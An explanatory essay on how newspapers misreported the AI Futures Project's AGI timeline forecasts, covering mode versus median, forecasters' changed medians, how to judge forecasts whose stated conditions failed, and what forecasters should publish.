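At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new timeline model, and newspapers soon reported that one of its forecasters, Kokotajlo, had pushed back his predicted date for the destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a Guardian story, reported that the forecast for AI that codes by itself had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. An Inc. article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company has just built a superhuman coder in April 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

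The AI Futures Project's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 27, 2026), distinguishes three kinds of date that reporters had mixed up: the most likely year (the mode), the median, and the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. That last date can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

A forecast's most likely year (the mode) can be well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a three-year delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

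Several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's result for median inputs. They also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, although the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default. Each forecaster's own median for AGI changed much less.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
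| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |
| Press version | 2027, the most likely year for automated coding | 2034, for superintelligence | 7 years later |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The Irish Examiner story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. The forecasters accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or new modal year. But *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post from the day of publication, had described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

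The error continued after the forecasts had changed. By April, the AI Futures Project had moved up by about a year and a half its median dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, which put Kokotajlo's around the middle of 2029. In October, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still reported that Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time in question. Voss attributed the delay to slower progress than expected and limits to scaling, whereas the AI Futures Project had attributed more of the change to improvements in its model than to new evidence about AI.

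The January correction fixed the statistics but described the forecasters' final views as forecasts of what will happen in the world. In August, the project admitted that some of the forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. Even a careful reader of the correction would have missed that condition.

A one-sentence summary can easily leave out a forecast's assumptions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, and writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecast that month assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Patel's summary doesn't mention this. The summary also puts Kokotajlo's chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, against about 20% for Erdil. A reader who wants to compare the two estimates first needs to know whether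 Kokotajlo and Erdil made the same assumption about governments.

### Telling a failed condition from an excuse

A missed date doesn't refute a forecast whose condition failed. If someone predicts AGI by 2028 provided that no war cuts off the chip supply, and a war does cut it off, the forecast was never tested. But a forecaster who first mentions that condition in 2029 is making an excuse.

A reader can tell a real unstated condition from an excuse by imagining that the original forecast is given to someone who has followed the news but doesn't know whether the milestone has arrived. If that person would say the condition had been broken, the forecaster can fairly appeal to it. If they would look for a broken condition only after hearing that the forecast had missed, it is an excuse. This test allows for a few conditions too obvious to write down. Nobody would hold a forecaster to a 2028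 date after a nuclear war, but few people would cancel the forecast because of a mild recession.

The failure must also be large enough to explain the miss. Suppose powerful AI arrives in September 2027, two months after the Redwood analyst's deadline, and Anthropic points to its decision to start pretraining its next model six weeks late. The delay happened, and Amodei announced it well before the deadline. But Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it would explain very little of a two-month miss. A law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would explain the miss better, since Lifland estimated that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. Estimates made before the deadline are especially valuable when the forecaster is also the company that chose to slow down.

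Forecasters who set aside misses because a condition failed should set aside successes for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events a 50% chance each, and 10 of them happen. If the forecaster excuses five of the misses and none of the successes, the record becomes 10 out of 15, or 67%, and a well-calibrated forecaster appears too cautious. The same practice can make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. Readers can check whether the forecaster has ever set aside a success because its condition failed. For example, if a forecast assumed no serious slowdown and AI arrives on time despite one, the forecast date was probably too late.

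A miss is only moderate evidence against a 50% forecast. Suppose a reader in late 2025 considered Anthropic's 50% and the Redwood analyst's 6% equally credible. If powerful AI clearly hasn't arrived by July 2027, the probability the reader gives Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to 35%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.94) is about 0.35. If it has arrived, that probability should rise to 89%. The analyst also thinks a single miss shouldn't change people's minds too much, but wants Anthropic to admit it and update its views. Anthropic could avoid doing either by claiming that its forecast depended on a condition nobody had stated.

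### What a forecaster should publish

- A precise milestone, with the dates by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. If there is also a most likely year, label it clearly.
- Every important condition, next to the dates and with a threshold, such as no delay of more than six months from any cause.
- A rough probability that the conditions will hold until the median date, and a rough forecast for what happens if they don't.
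- The model's output and the forecaster's final view, side by side, with the reasons for any difference.
- Two or three measurable things that should happen within a year if the forecast is right.
- The previous forecast in the same terms, so that readers can compare a median with a median.
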